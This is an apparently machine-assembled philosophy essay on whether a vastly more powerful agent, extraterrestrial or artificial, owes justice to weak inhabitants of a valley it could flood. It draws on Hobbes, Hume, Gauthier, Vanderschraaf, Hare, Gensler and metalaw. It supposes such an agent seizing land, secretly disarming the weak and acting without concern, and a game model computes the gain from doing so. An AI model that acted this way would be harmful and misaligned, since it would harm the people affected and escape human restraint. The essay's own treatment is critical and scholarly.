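1. If a being could acquire the capacities that give a certain status, while remaining the same individual, it has that status now.
2. Technology could give human adults the capacities of higher-status beings.
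3. The adults would remain the same individuals.
4. Therefore human adults already have the higher status.

If the argument worked, it would remove much of Agar's worry. Creating higher-status beings would not demote anyone who could become one.

Terrill rejects a similar argument, which starts from the fact that people give children the same moral status as adults because of how they will develop. A child normally grows into an adult, whereas an ordinary adult does not normally grow into a post-person. Terrill thinks the adult is more like an animal that scientists could enhance by adding human stem cells. Even if the enhancement would raise the animal's status, nobody treats ordinary animals as if they already had the higher status.

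This in effect means that inborn potential counts but conferred potential does not. Anyone who rejects that distinction can keep the first premise only by accepting that any mice the agent could enhance are also its equals. The third premise is also doubtful, because a person might not survive such a large change.

If the distinction is kept, the valley's children would again outrank the adults raising them. The agent would then have to spare a valley of children, though it could flood one where ordinary adults lived. Someone who finds this hard to believe can deny that potential confers status, or can agree with Buchanan that no status is higher than that of persons.

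## Justice as mutual advantage, and why great power escapes it

Even if no being counts for more than a person, the stronger agent may ask why it should act on that when the adults in the valley can neither punish nor repay it. According to the view philosophers call justice as mutual advantage, justice consists of rules that each party gains by accepting. If the agent gains nothing from such rules, it owes the inhabitants nothing as a matter of justice. Their inability to punish or repay the agent therefore affects what justice requires of it, not just what it has a motive to do.

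### Melos and irresistible power

In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian force landed on Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. The Greek historian Thucydides describes a meeting where the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss whether it is just to demand the island's submission. They argue that justice comes into question only between parties with equal power to compel each other, and that otherwise the strong take what they can and the weak have to give way. The Melians therefore appeal to Athens's own interests, warning that an attack will turn other neutral cities into enemies and that Sparta may come to their defence. The Athenians dismiss these dangers and besiege the city. After it surrenders, they kill the men and enslave the women and children.

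The envoys might mean only that strong powers do behave this way, which would not show that they do no wrong. Hobbes's *Leviathan* has an argument for the bolder claim. Hobbes holds that nothing is unjust in the state of nature, where no common power makes laws. Everyone there has a natural right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. But he thinks people are equals, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, so nobody is strong enough to use this right. People therefore give it up and form a government that can protect them.

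In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers a man of "Power Irresistible", who would have had no reason to give up his natural right to all things and could have ruled everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes derives God's right to rule from this kind of power, not from God's having created people. In Hobbes's reading of the Book of Job, Job has not sinned, and God justifies Job's suffering by pointing to his own power.

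For Hobbes, a natural right is only a freedom from obligation, so he isn't claiming that everything an irresistible ruler does is good. He also expects bad conduct to bring natural punishments, such as rebellion against negligent princes. But nobody in the valley is able to rebel, so the agent, which has no agreement to keep, doesn't have to fear rebellion either.

### Hume's powerless creatures

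Hume rejects the idea that justice began with a contract, because he thinks promises have no force until people have a convention of keeping them (Pack and Schliesser 2006, *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice*). Conventions develop gradually, as people learn from experience that they cannot live together without rules. In *Of Justice*, Hume argues that public utility is the only origin of justice. Rules about property would be pointless if there were plenty of everything, or if everyone were perfectly generous.

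They would also be pointless, he thinks, between parties of very unequal power. He imagines creatures that live among humans and are rational, but are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist and can never make humans feel the effects of their resentment. In the passage, which Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, quotes in full, Hume reaches four conclusions:

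- Humans would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures".
- Humans would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice toward them.
- The creatures would have no rights or property against humans. They would keep their possessions only by permission, and would have to give up at once whatever humans wanted.
- The relationship would not be a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

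Hume's view does not permit cruelty toward such creatures. Zagorac explains that they can be victims of inhumanity, though not of injustice. Hume stipulates that they are rational, so he does not exclude them from justice for being unable to reason. The adults in the valley fit his description closely, and they stand to lose land and houses, the external goods that his rules of justice exist to protect. If the agent took the valley, Hume could condemn it as inhumane but not as unjust.

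Hume's real-world example of such a relationship is the one between humans and animals. He also says Europeans were "tempted to imagine" that they had the same superiority over the native peoples of the Americas, and the word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. He says women can usually break up men's confederacy against them. His argument still makes justice depend heavily on whether the weaker party can fight back.

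### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier rebuilt the tradition on the theory of rational choice. When people cooperate, they produce a surplus over what they could get without cooperating. Gauthier identifies justice with the restraints that rational, self-interested people would accept to share in this surplus.

Justice as mutual advantage leaves out beings that have nothing to offer in return. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, quotes Gauthier's admission that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The philosopher Peter Vallentyne adds children and future generations. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, reports Vallentyne's explanation that these groups offer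 able adults no benefit the adults can't obtain on their own.

Having something valuable therefore does not guarantee anyone a place in the bargain. The inhabitants have a valley, and perhaps useful skills, but the agent can take the valley without asking and does not need the skills. To have a place, they would need something the agent could get only with their consent.

Gauthier knew that many readers would find such results unacceptable, and he advised them to trust the theory over their intuitions. He asked what weight an intuition could have against the theory if morality has to fit within rational choice.

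### When restraint pays

A simple repeated interaction shows how restraint depends on power. In each round there are 10 units to divide. If the agent shares, it keeps 6. If it takes all 10, the inhabitants resist and it loses k units in every later round. The agent's discount factor, d, measures how much it cares about the future. A unit in the next round is worth d units now, where d is between 0 and 1.

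Sharing in every round is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + …, which comes to 6/(1 − d).

Taking everything in every round is worth 10 + d(10 − k)/(1 − d).

Sharing is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives 6 ≥ 10 − dk, or dk ≥ 4.

The result makes sense because taking everything gains the agent 4 extra units in each round. Resistance starts one round late, so it has to take away more than 4 units per round to make up for the delay. The table shows how patient the agent must be for restraint to be the better policy, and what each policy is worth to an agent with d = 0.9.

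| Cost of resistance, k | Lowest d at which sharing pays | Value of sharing at d = 0.9 | Value of taking everything at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 60 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 60 | 55 |
| 4 | None below 1 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | None below 1 | 60 | 73 |
| 0 | None below 1 | 60 | 100 |

Patience doesn't help the inhabitants when k is 4 or less, although it is the usual explanation of why self-interested parties cooperate. If k is 3, an agent with d = 0.9 gains 13 units by taking everything instead of sharing, and a more patient agent with d = 0.99 gains 103. A patient agent that feels no concern for its weak neighbours is therefore more dangerous to them than an impatient one.

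The inhabitants might keep something by accepting worse terms. With k = 3, they could give the agent 8 units and keep 2, and the agent would accept this split if d were at least about 0.67. With k = 0, they could not keep anything. Rawls objected to such arrangements, arguing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

The actual flood would be worse for the inhabitants than the repeated game, because it would happen only once and might leave nobody in the valley to resist. Someone else could punish the agent, and fear of a still stronger being might restrain it, but that protection would not come from any power the inhabitants have.

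### Objections to tying justice to power

Brian Barry, whose *Theories of Justice* (1989) is one of the main critical studies of this tradition, pointed out that humans could end up in the position of Hume's creatures. In his example, as Zagorac reports it, humans meet a species with much more advanced technology, and on Hume's account the duties of justice would be suspended at once. Barry apparently thought they would be suspended even among humans, but that seems too strong. The adults in the valley can still injure and help one another, so they would still benefit from rules among themselves about who owns which house, though they would have no such rules with the agent.

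A follower of Hume could accept this result and insist that the newcomers would still have duties of humanity. But Barry's example shows how fragile claims of justice become when they depend on power. A family could lose the right to its home overnight because a ship had arrived, although nothing about the family had changed. The agent could also end its own duties by making the inhabitants weaker. In the repeated interaction, an agent with d = 0.9 would share if k were 5. If it could secretly disarm the inhabitants until k was 3, doing so would be worth up to 13 units to it, and afterwards it would owe them nothing. Most people would say that disarming them in order to rob them made the wrong worse.

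Allen Buchanan made a more general objection in 1990. He contrasted justice as reciprocity, in which a being's claims depend on its ability to contribute to cooperation, with subject-centred justice, in which basic rights depend on features of the being itself, such as its needs. One reason to prefer subject-centred justice is that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how others have organised society. Someone who cannot read may be a valuable farmhand but of no use in an office. If the people who design the economy owe nothing to those who can't contribute to it, they can exclude the farmhand by choosing an economy based on office work, then say that he has no claim. A far more capable agent could do the same to humans by building an economy in which their labour was worthless.

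A defender of mutual advantage can reply that subject-centred justice may describe what the inhabitants are owed, but leaves open why a self-interested agent should care. One of the main attractions of mutual advantage is that it assumes little about people's motives, which favours it over its rivals among people of similar strength. It loses this advantage in the valley, because there it gives the agent no reason for restraint either.

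Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) criticises the social contract tradition more broadly. In this tradition, people of roughly equal power leave the state of nature because they all expect to benefit. Nussbaum argues that this leaves out animals and excludes people with serious disabilities, or at best postpones their claims. Even Rawls, whose theory is much less concerned with bargaining power than Gauthier's, set aside permanent disabilities that prevent people from cooperating in the usual sense. Sugden quotes Rawls's explanation that we should not expect an account of justice to cover every case of right and wrong.

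Nussbaum traces the problem to a confusion between who makes the principles of justice and whom the principles are for. The principles may have to protect the interests of people who cannot take part in negotiating them. Her theory starts from the dignity of each individual and requires that everyone be able to reach a minimum level of certain central capabilities, such as bodily health. She extends this approach to animals, whose capabilities differ by species, so on her view the animals in the valley would have claims of justice too.

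This seems right about whom the principles are for. A rule can be coherent even if only the strong can make it and it protects only the weak. But Nussbaum expects people to support such rules partly out of compassion and a commitment to justice, so an agent without these motives would need some other reason to adopt the rules.

### How much humanity can protect

If the inhabitants were safe under Hume's laws of humanity, it might not matter much that he withholds the word "justice". Zagorac argues that they would not be safe, for four reasons:

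- Humanity has a wide reach in feeling but a narrow one in practice. People can sympathise with any creature that feels, yet they mostly help those close to them.
- Even toward those people, it usually leaves open how much anyone must do. Hume recognises some duties, such as a father's duty to care for his children, but he treats much benevolence as something that makes a person admirable.
- Gentle usage leaves the difference in power as it is, and does not protect the weaker party's interests when they conflict with the stronger party's.
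- The stronger party decides what is good for the weaker. In Michael Ridge's example, travellers on an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The beings understand the danger and refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force to a planet where they will live equally well.

The third reason is the most serious one for the valley. The agent could warn the inhabitants, carry them carefully to another valley and then flood their own, and it is hard to see what in Hume's laws of humanity would forbid this. (The fourth belongs to the wider question of what benevolent rulers owe the people in their care.)

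Sugden thinks this kind of criticism underestimates Hume. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that the rich have a moral obligation to share their surplus with people in need. Parishes in eighteenth-century Britain had to support their destitute inhabitants, and taxed local property to do so. Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen such laws as making this obligation specific. For Hume, duties of humanity and duties of justice arise from different feelings, but neither kind need be weaker than the other or harder to turn into law.

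This is a good reply to anyone who takes Hume to mean that helping the weak is optional. It is less reassuring in the valley, where no parish or government can make the agent meet its obligations.

The agent might lack the relevant feelings. In *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, a modernised version of the book that contains the passage on powerless creatures, Hume traces the final moral verdict to a feeling that nature has made universal in humans. He also writes there that the only real privilege of a high position is being able to shelter those below, a thought that might move a human king. But an extraterrestrial or artificial agent might understand exactly how much the inhabitants would suffer and not care.

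Adam Smith, as Pack and Schliesser explain, thought that his friend Hume paid too little attention to resentment and credited people with too much reflection about what is useful to society. Even the most thoughtless people hate injustice and enjoy seeing it punished, though few of them have considered why society needs justice. Hume's creatures can feel resentment but cannot make anyone suffer for it. If an act is unjust because an impartial observer would share the victim's resentment, the victim does not need to be able to retaliate. The adults in the valley would then have a complaint of justice against the agent, even though they could not force the agent to act on it.

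### Readings that are kinder to Hume

Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that Hume seems to assume too quickly that conventions cannot protect those who had no part in making them. Children, for example, do not make laws, but they have rights under the laws that adults agree on. Baier thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the conventions of the powerful could protect the powerless, but the powerless cannot depend on them to do so.

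Baier also thinks that Hume was writing mainly about women. In the *Treatise* he had discussed the stricter rules of chastity that society imposed on them, which naturally raised the question of whether women had been parties to those rules. If Baier is right, the passage can be read as describing what happens to people who have no say. The balance of power can also change. Zagorac, drawing on Baier, suggests that creatures who found a way to make their resentment felt could fight to change the conventions.

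The philosopher Simon Hope reads Hume more narrowly. He suggests that Hume speaks of another species to exclude such extreme inequality among humans, who depend on one another. Hope (2010) also argues, against Barry and Nussbaum, that Hume does not build mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice, the background conditions in which questions of justice arise. This reading may answer the charge that Hume leaves out women or disabled people, but it does not help the inhabitants, because the gap between them and the agent is as extreme as the one Hume describes.

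Baier's reading is more useful to the inhabitants, but it too has a limit. Adults have to settle rules with one another, and they can extend those rules to cover their children. A single dominant agent needs no convention with anyone, so it has no such rules to extend to the inhabitants. It could adopt its own rule to spare them, but it could drop that rule whenever it liked.

### Vanderschraaf's model

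Peter Vanderschraaf's *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) gives the most developed reply to what he calls the Vulnerability Objection, the complaint that justice as mutual advantage denies its benefits to the people who most need them. He argues that the objection assumes a Contribution Requirement, under which only those who can and do contribute to the surplus may have a share. He rejects this requirement because a rule can refuse a share to people who could contribute but won't, without refusing one to people who can't. He worries that without the requirement the theory may include too much, since it could extend justice to embryos and some animals.

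To show that such a rule could be stable, he constructs a game, which Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes in detail. It works like this:

1. Members of a community meet in pairs over an indefinite number of rounds, with a new partner each time.
2. Chance decides whether a member is a provider, who produces a good, an active recipient or an inactive recipient.
3. The provider offers the recipient a share. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient can do nothing, and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.
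4. A member who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Innocent providers give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones, and innocent active recipients reject every offer from a guilty provider.

A provider who meets an inactive recipient would gain in that round by keeping everything, but would then be guilty and get nothing from others when it needed help. Since everyone is inactive some of the time, everyone does better if providers always share than if they share only with active recipients. This can hold even when luck is uneven. In the hardest case that Eriksson reports, one member meets only inactive recipients as a provider, but still benefits from universal sharing if it is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

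The game shows that self-interested people can have a stable practice of sharing with someone who never contributes. Eriksson doubts that they would choose it, because if they can tell who will always be inactive, they could do better still by sharing only with everyone else. If nine people each produce 10 units and share equally with a tenth who produces nothing, each gets 9, but without the tenth person each would get 10. The threat of punishment makes the more inclusive rule stable once it exists, but it could do the same for almost any rule. Vanderschraaf still has to explain why self-interested people would set up punishments to enforce this rule and not one that leaves them with more.

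Eriksson considers several ways people with severe disabilities might count as contributors, such as giving love or helping to build trust. Each covers only some people, and it seems wrong for anyone's survival to depend on being lovable enough. She finds an evolutionary explanation more promising. Our ancestors may have come to share widely because working out who could never reciprocate took too much effort. That would not protect the inhabitants, since the agent could work it out with almost no effort.

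Van Schoelandt distinguishes three versions of the Vulnerability Objection: that justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it is unlikely to protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first by showing that protection is possible in communities like the one it describes. Van Schoelandt concedes that nobody can guarantee protection, but argues that a theory of justice need not do so, and leaves the question of how likely protection is to further research.

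For one dominant agent, even the first answer fails, because the agent does not meet the conditions that make the game work:

| Condition | In Vanderschraaf's community | One dominant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needing help | Everyone is inactive some of the time | Never needs a share from anyone |
| Power to refuse | Active recipients can destroy the provider's good | Nobody can destroy what it produces |
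| Punishment by others | A guilty member loses future shares | Has no peers whose refusal would cost it anything |
| Repeated meetings | The game continues indefinitely | Can take the valley once and for all |

Vanderschraaf's wider theory leads to the same result. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *The circumstances of justice*, argues that the conditions usually attributed to Hume, including rough equality, are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. A chapter of the same name in his later book *Strategic Justice* replaces them with other conditions. The parties must be able to reach several different conventions by all contributing to a surplus, and each contributor must risk being let down by the others. The agent needs no contribution from the inhabitants and runs no such risk.

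The inhabitants of the valley might fare better among several agents of similar strength. A hundred agents that each sometimes broke down and needed the others would have Vanderschraaf's reason to share with one another, and their rule might also cover the inhabitants. Eriksson's objection would still apply, because the agents could all keep more if the rule protected only agents.

Sugden suggests how they might adopt the wider rule anyway. His example is a group of workers who pay into a collection whenever one of them is sick. A worker who fails to pay loses his good standing and therefore his claim to help. If the group decides that people who can never pay are always in good standing, everyone who can pay has a selfish reason to support them, as long as there are not too many. Sugden thinks a sense of humanity, rather than mutual advantage, would lead the workers to include these people.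 Similarly, the inhabitants would need enough of the agents to care about them when the rule was made. After that, even an agent that did not care would lose its claim to the other agents' help if it flooded the valley.

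## The Golden Rule as imagined role reversal

Someone who follows the Golden Rule imagines being in the other's position, asks what they would want there, and acts on the answer whether or not the other could ever do the same for them. They can do this for a newborn baby, or for a dying stranger who will never repay anyone. So although people sometimes call the rule the ethic of reciprocity, it is not a bargain. A bargain would give the stronger agent no reason to spare the valley, since the inhabitants have nothing to offer in return.

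Returning like for like differs from imagined role reversal because it depends on what the other party has done or will do. Freitas (1977), in *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials*, lists sayings of both kinds as versions of the Golden Rule. Seneca warns that people must expect others to treat them as they have treated others. The agent can ignore this warning, because nobody in the valley can treat the agent well or badly. A saying from the Jain scriptures, that a man should treat all living creatures as he himself would be treated, contains no such warning and covers the valley's animals as well as its people.

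### Two forms of the rule, and Kant's objection

Understanding Humanism's *What's wrong with the Golden Rule* describes two forms of the rule. In the positive form, people should treat others as they would want to be treated in the same situation. In the negative form, which some call the Silver Rule, people should not treat others in ways they would dislike being treated. Many people see these as two applications of one rule.

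The difference matters more as an agent becomes more powerful. Under the negative form, the agent must not flood the valley if it would hate to lose its own home, but it need not help the inhabitants. The positive form also requires it to help them, and a more powerful agent can help more. It could cure their illnesses and warn them of every storm, and anyone in their place would probably want it to.

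Immanuel Kant attacks the negative form in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He calls it trivial and denies that it could be a universal law, for three reasons:

- It is no basis for duties to oneself.
- It is no basis for a duty to help others. Many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from helping anyone.
- A criminal could use it against the judge, who would not like to go to prison either.

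The point about helping applies well to the stronger agent. It could gladly agree to a world in which nobody helps anybody, because it risks nothing by giving up all claim to others' help. A human who gives up that claim is taking a risk, since he may fall ill tomorrow.

However, the agent would then be asking what it wants in its own position, where it needs no help. If it has to ask what it would want in the inhabitants' position, it must imagine being dependent as they are, without its own self-sufficiency. The criminal's argument also looks weaker once the judge imagines being the criminal's next victim as well as the criminal. Kant's objection therefore counts against a careless statement of the rule, and most later work on the rule has been an attempt to state it more carefully.

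### Gensler's consistency condition

The philosopher Harry Gensler defends the Golden Rule in *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, partly by rewording it. His version, which he presents as a theorem in a chapter called *The Golden Rule*, is "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." The same situation includes the other party's characteristics, such as their likes and dislikes, as well as their surroundings.

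The word "only" matters too. Gensler's rule does not directly command any particular act. It forbids a combination, which jorndoe (2022), in *Gensler's Golden Rule*, a post on a philosophy forum, sets out as a pair:

- I do something to another.
- I am unwilling that, if I were in the same situation, someone do that to me.

The agent would be inconsistent if it flooded the valley but was unwilling to be flooded out by anyone in the same situation. It could become consistent either by leaving the valley alone or by becoming willing to be flooded out. Similarly, someone who believes that all metals sink and that the metal in front of them is floating has to give up one of these beliefs, but logic does not determine which.

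The condition follows from some simpler demands:

1. Someone who is conscientious does only what they believe is permissible.
2. Someone who is impartial makes the same judgement about any two cases that are exactly alike, whoever is in them. If they think they may flood a valley, they must think that someone else may flood them out in the same situation.
3. Someone who thinks others may do something to them is, if they are conscientious, willing for it to happen.
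4. Therefore a conscientious and impartial agent that floods the valley is willing for someone to flood it out in the same situation.

None of these steps depends on strength or repayment, so the conclusion applies to an agent of any power. The second step is the most important because it connects the agent's treatment of others with their treatment of it. The third is more doubtful. A chess player thinks her opponent is allowed to take her queen, but she does not want him to. "Willing" must therefore mean something weaker than wanting, such as not objecting. But the weaker the meaning, the easier the test is to pass. The agent could pass by saying that it would hate to be flooded out but would have no grounds for complaint.

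Gensler recommends four steps for applying the rule: know how the action would affect others, imagine being on the receiving end, test for consistency, and then act. The stronger agent should be better than any human at finding out the effects, but it is less clear whether it can imagine being on the receiving end.

### Hare's derivation from universal prescriptions

The British philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive a Golden Rule from the meaning of the word "ought". Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, identifies two features that Hare finds in moral judgements:

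- They are prescriptive. Someone who sincerely accepts that an act ought to be done is committed to the prescription "Let it be done".
- They are universalizable. Someone who makes a moral judgement is committed to the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, regardless of who is who. To borrow an example from the profile *Richard Hare*, I can't say that it is wrong for me to break a promise to you but not wrong for you to break the same promise to me when our roles are exactly reversed.

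The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains Hare's own example. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B is thinking of sending A to prison.

1. Suppose B says that he ought to put A in prison.
2. He is then committed to a principle, for instance that creditors should imprison their debtors when they cannot get their money back any other way.
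3. That principle applies to B's own debt, so he must prescribe that C put him in prison.
4. B does not want to go to prison, so he is unwilling to prescribe this.
5. Therefore B cannot sincerely say that he ought to put A in prison.

B's debt to C makes the argument vivid but is not essential. Even if B owed nothing, his principle would commit him to prescribing that someone imprison him if he is ever in A's situation. This makes the argument relevant to the valley, since the agent will never be one of the inhabitants.

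The two features together would not be enough to stop B. The argument also requires that B doesn't want to go to prison and can imagine feeling the same way in the reversed case. Coetzee stresses that Hare's method requires knowledge of people's desires as well as logic. A creditor who really did not mind prison could pass the test.

### Whether the agent can refuse

Universalizability prevents the agent from escaping through a principle that mentions it by name, such as "This agent may take any valley it likes." Coetzee explains this with Hare's example of a British chancellor who imposes an economic squeeze because it improves Great Britain's balance of payments. The chancellor has a universal reason only if a similar improvement would also give a chancellor in another country a reason to impose a squeeze. The agent therefore has to appeal to a feature that others could share, such as its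 intelligence.

The agent could instead refuse to make moral judgements. Hare accepts that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality in this way. The agent would flood the valley without claiming that it ought to or even that it may. This is consistent, but the agent would then have no basis for saying that anyone else had wronged it. That would be a serious loss for a human, who often needs to make complaints that others will accept, but it may not matter to the agent.

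A bolder agent could keep making moral judgements and prescribe that the weak always yield to the strong. This principle is universal because it refers to no particular individual. To hold it sincerely, the agent has to accept that it should lose its own home if it were weak, and few people who admire strength have thought seriously about that. But an agent that had done so and still accepted the principle would be what Hare calls a fanatic, someone so devoted to an ideal that they would sacrifice their own interests to it.

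In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare allowed that the fanatic escapes his argument. He later tried to prevent this by treating ideals as one kind of preference. On this view, someone who imagines another person's situation must give that person's preferences as much weight as their own. The agent's ideal then counts only as much as the agent cares about it, and the agent must weigh it against the preferences of everyone the flood would harm. Letting the ideal override stronger preferences would be a form of egoism.

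The later argument depends on the extra premise that knowing someone else's preferences about their situation means having the same preferences about that situation yourself. Coetzee calls this the Knowledge Requirement. Hare presents it as a conceptual truth, but Coetzee sees it as a departure from Hare's earlier claim that everything he needs follows from the logic of moral words. An agent that denies the premise does not seem to contradict itself, even if it makes the chilling statement, "I know that they would hate it, and that I would hate it in their place, and I still prescribe that they yield."

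Hare knew what it was like to depend on a much stronger party, having been made to help build the Burma railway as a prisoner of war. In an unpublished paper from 1949–50, he imagines an interpreter in a Japanese camp trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work. The interpreter can make the commander see what his choice will do to the men, but he cannot make the choice for him. This seems to describe what role reversal can achieve more accurately than Hare's later theory does.

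Even if that theory succeeded, it would not fully protect the inhabitants. Hare's agent imagines itself in everyone else's place and adds up all the preferences, including its own. It would flood the valley if its own gain were large enough. So Hare's version of the Golden Rule gives the inhabitants equal consideration but not equal status.

### Three ways to change places

"What would I want in your place?" is ambiguous. Suppose that a two-year-old runs after a ball toward a busy road, and an adult grabs her. The adult could test this act in several ways:

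- **My desires in your place.** The adult keeps her own tastes and opinions and imagines only the child's circumstances. This is close to the everyday reading, which, as *Golden Rule introduction* describes it, starts from how I like others to treat me.
- **Your desires in your place.** The adult considers what the child wants, which is the ball.
- **My present wish about the case where I am you.** The adult asks what she now wants someone to do in a hypothetical case in which she is two years old, knows nothing about traffic and wants the ball.

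The first reading permits grabbing the child, because an adult does not want a car to hit her. But it would also rule out much of ordinary childcare, because she would resent a fixed bedtime or having someone hold her hand in every car park. If the child's desires decide the matter, the adult may not grab her. On the last reading the adult may grab her, because she now wants someone to stop her if she were in the child's place, even though she would struggle and scream at the time. Gensler's condition has this form, since it tests present willingness about a hypothetical situation.

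The valley gives different results:

| Whose wishes decide | May the adult grab the child? | May the agent flood the valley? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| My desires in your place | Yes, but much other childcare fails | Perhaps, if the agent would not care about such homes | Ignores how the other differs from me |
| Your desires in your place | No | No | Gives mistaken or unjust desires the final say |
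| My present wish about the case where I am you | Yes | Probably not, but the answer depends on the agent's values | Lets my values settle what happens to you |

An agent that imagines itself in the inhabitants' place but keeps its own desires might hardly regret losing a cottage and an orchard, and might expect to be glad to move somewhere with more power. If it considers what the inhabitants want, it must leave the valley alone. This second reading gives no guidance about beings that do not yet have wishes, which is a difficulty when Hare and Gensler apply the rule to abortion.

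What the agent now wants for itself as an inhabitant is harder to predict. If it cares what would happen to it there, it will probably be unwilling for anyone to flood its home. But it might think that a life with such limited abilities hardly matters, and be willing for someone to drown it for a good enough purpose. The reading that works best for the child could therefore be dangerous for the valley's inhabitants.

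The adult grabs the child for the child's own sake, whereas the flood is for the agent's benefit. The rule could require the agent to ignore that benefit and ask only what it would now want for its own good if it were an inhabitant. The agent would then find it much harder to excuse the flood, but it would still rely on its own view of what is good for people like the inhabitants.

Hare's later theory combines the last two readings. The adult makes the prescription now, but she must give full weight to what the child wants. She can still grab the child, because a brief desire for a ball counts for little against all the desires the child will have if she survives. The inhabitants' desire to keep their homes is strong, lasting and well informed, so the agent can't discount it in this way.

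### Imagining a much simpler mind

All three readings require the agent to put itself in someone else's place, but it may not be possible for the agent to be that other individual. Hare holds that the word "I" implies nothing about what kind of thing the speaker is. He thinks he could have been Napoleon, and that he can even consider situations in which he is a stove, a mountain or a tree. But considering these is pointless, because he could not care what happened to him if he were a stove.

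Zeno Vendler objected that this confuses two claims. The word "I" may only point to whoever is speaking, without describing them, but it does not follow that there is a subject with no features of its own that could have lived any life at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more modest exercise. I can imagine being Napoleon, in the sense of imagining what his experience was like, without imagining that I am Napoleon.

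The difficulty grows with the distance between the two minds. Suppose the agent tries to imagine being one of the mice in the valley. If it keeps its memory and intelligence, it is imagining a highly intelligent mind in a mouse's body, which might suffer from boredom and humiliation that no mouse feels. If it gives them up, nothing seems to remain that would make the imagined mouse the agent rather than just a mouse. Coetzee raises this objection even about role reversal between humans. In Coetzee's view, nobody can coherently say who the person in the reversed role is supposed to be, so the desires in that role are not properly the decision-maker's own, and knowing about them does not by itself give the decision-maker a reason to act on them.

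The agent may not need to be identical to the mouse. It could study what frightens the mouse and how hard it tries to escape, then give the mouse's fear the same weight as an equally strong fear of its own. This avoids the puzzle about identity and explains why stoves, which have no fears, don't count. But the agent would then be applying equal consideration directly, and imagining the change of places would only make the mouse's fear more vivid.

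Imagining the role reversal also doesn't guarantee that the agent will care. Most humans who vividly imagine someone else's pain feel some urge to stop it, but an artificial or extraterrestrial mind might represent the pain perfectly without feeling that urge. People may be similarly indifferent to a very different future self, as in McMahan's example of becoming like a god, and the agent might care just as little about a hypothetical self that was a mouse.

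### Haley's law for unlike minds

In 1956 Andrew Haley, an American space lawyer, gave a paper in Rome on what he called metalaw, the law that would govern relations between intelligent beings of different natures. He rejected the Golden Rule as a basis for it. According to Freitas, Haley thought that treating extraterrestrials as humans wish to be treated might destroy them. For example, people could kill a visitor from a cold, dry world by filling its room with warm, moist air.

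Haley proposed a replacement, which he called the Great Rule: each party should treat the other as the other wants to be treated. This avoids the mistake about the air, because the hosts would have to find out what their visitor could breathe. A human who applied the Golden Rule by imagining having the visitor's needs would avoid it too, since nobody who needed cold, dry air would want warm air. So Haley's objection works against relying on one's own desires, but not against every form of role reversal.

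Finding out what the Great Rule requires may itself do harm. Freitas (1977) points out in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* that learning what another civilisation wants requires some contact with it, and that contact may damage its culture. Even knowing that a more advanced civilisation exists might disturb that culture. The agent in the valley could perhaps learn a good deal by watching from a distance, but it could not ask questions without revealing itself.

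Haley also had to deal with hostile beings, and argued that almost any civilisation humans met would be far weaker or far stronger than they were. Humans could easily restrain the weaker ones, and the stronger ones would probably be kind because they would have no reason to fear humans. Freitas complains that this solves the problem "by defining it away". Freitas would allow humans to use just enough force to prevent harm. He seems right to be dissatisfied, because the agent has nothing to fear from the valley but still wants the land.

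### Fasan's rules and Freitas's alternative

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan tried to turn metalaw into a system. He started from Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that could be valid as laws for everyone. He added a few assumptions about extraterrestrials, such as that they are intelligent and have a will to live, and derived eleven rules in order of importance. Four of them bear directly on unequal power:

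- All intelligent races have in principle equal rights and values (rule 3).
- Every race is entitled to its own living space (rule 6).
- Preserving one race takes priority over developing another (rule 8).
- Helping another race is an ethical principle but not a legal duty (rule 11).

Rule 6 protects the valley's adults even from an agent that would move them gently somewhere else. Hume's laws of humanity did not clearly protect them from that. If moving them would destroy them as a people, rule 8 also puts their survival ahead of the agent's plans for growth. Rule 11 answers the worry about unlimited help by making help legally optional. The rules are about intelligent races, so they do nothing for the animals unless the animals count as intelligent.

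Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, thinks the system has one serious flaw, the categorical imperative itself. Kant divided beings into rational and non-rational, and did not consider that some forms of awareness might be as far above human reason as human reason is above simple reactions. Freitas argues that Kant's test cannot govern dealings between different orders of mind, just as it cannot tell humans how to treat beehives or termite mounds.

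The comparison does not fully support Freitas's argument. Kant's test hardly applies to beehives because bees cannot act on principles. The adults in the valley can, however poor their reasoning looks to the agent, so they still count as rational under Kant's division. To exclude them, Freitas would have to show that the higher kind of mind no longer used principles, or that its principles could not apply to ordinary reasoners.

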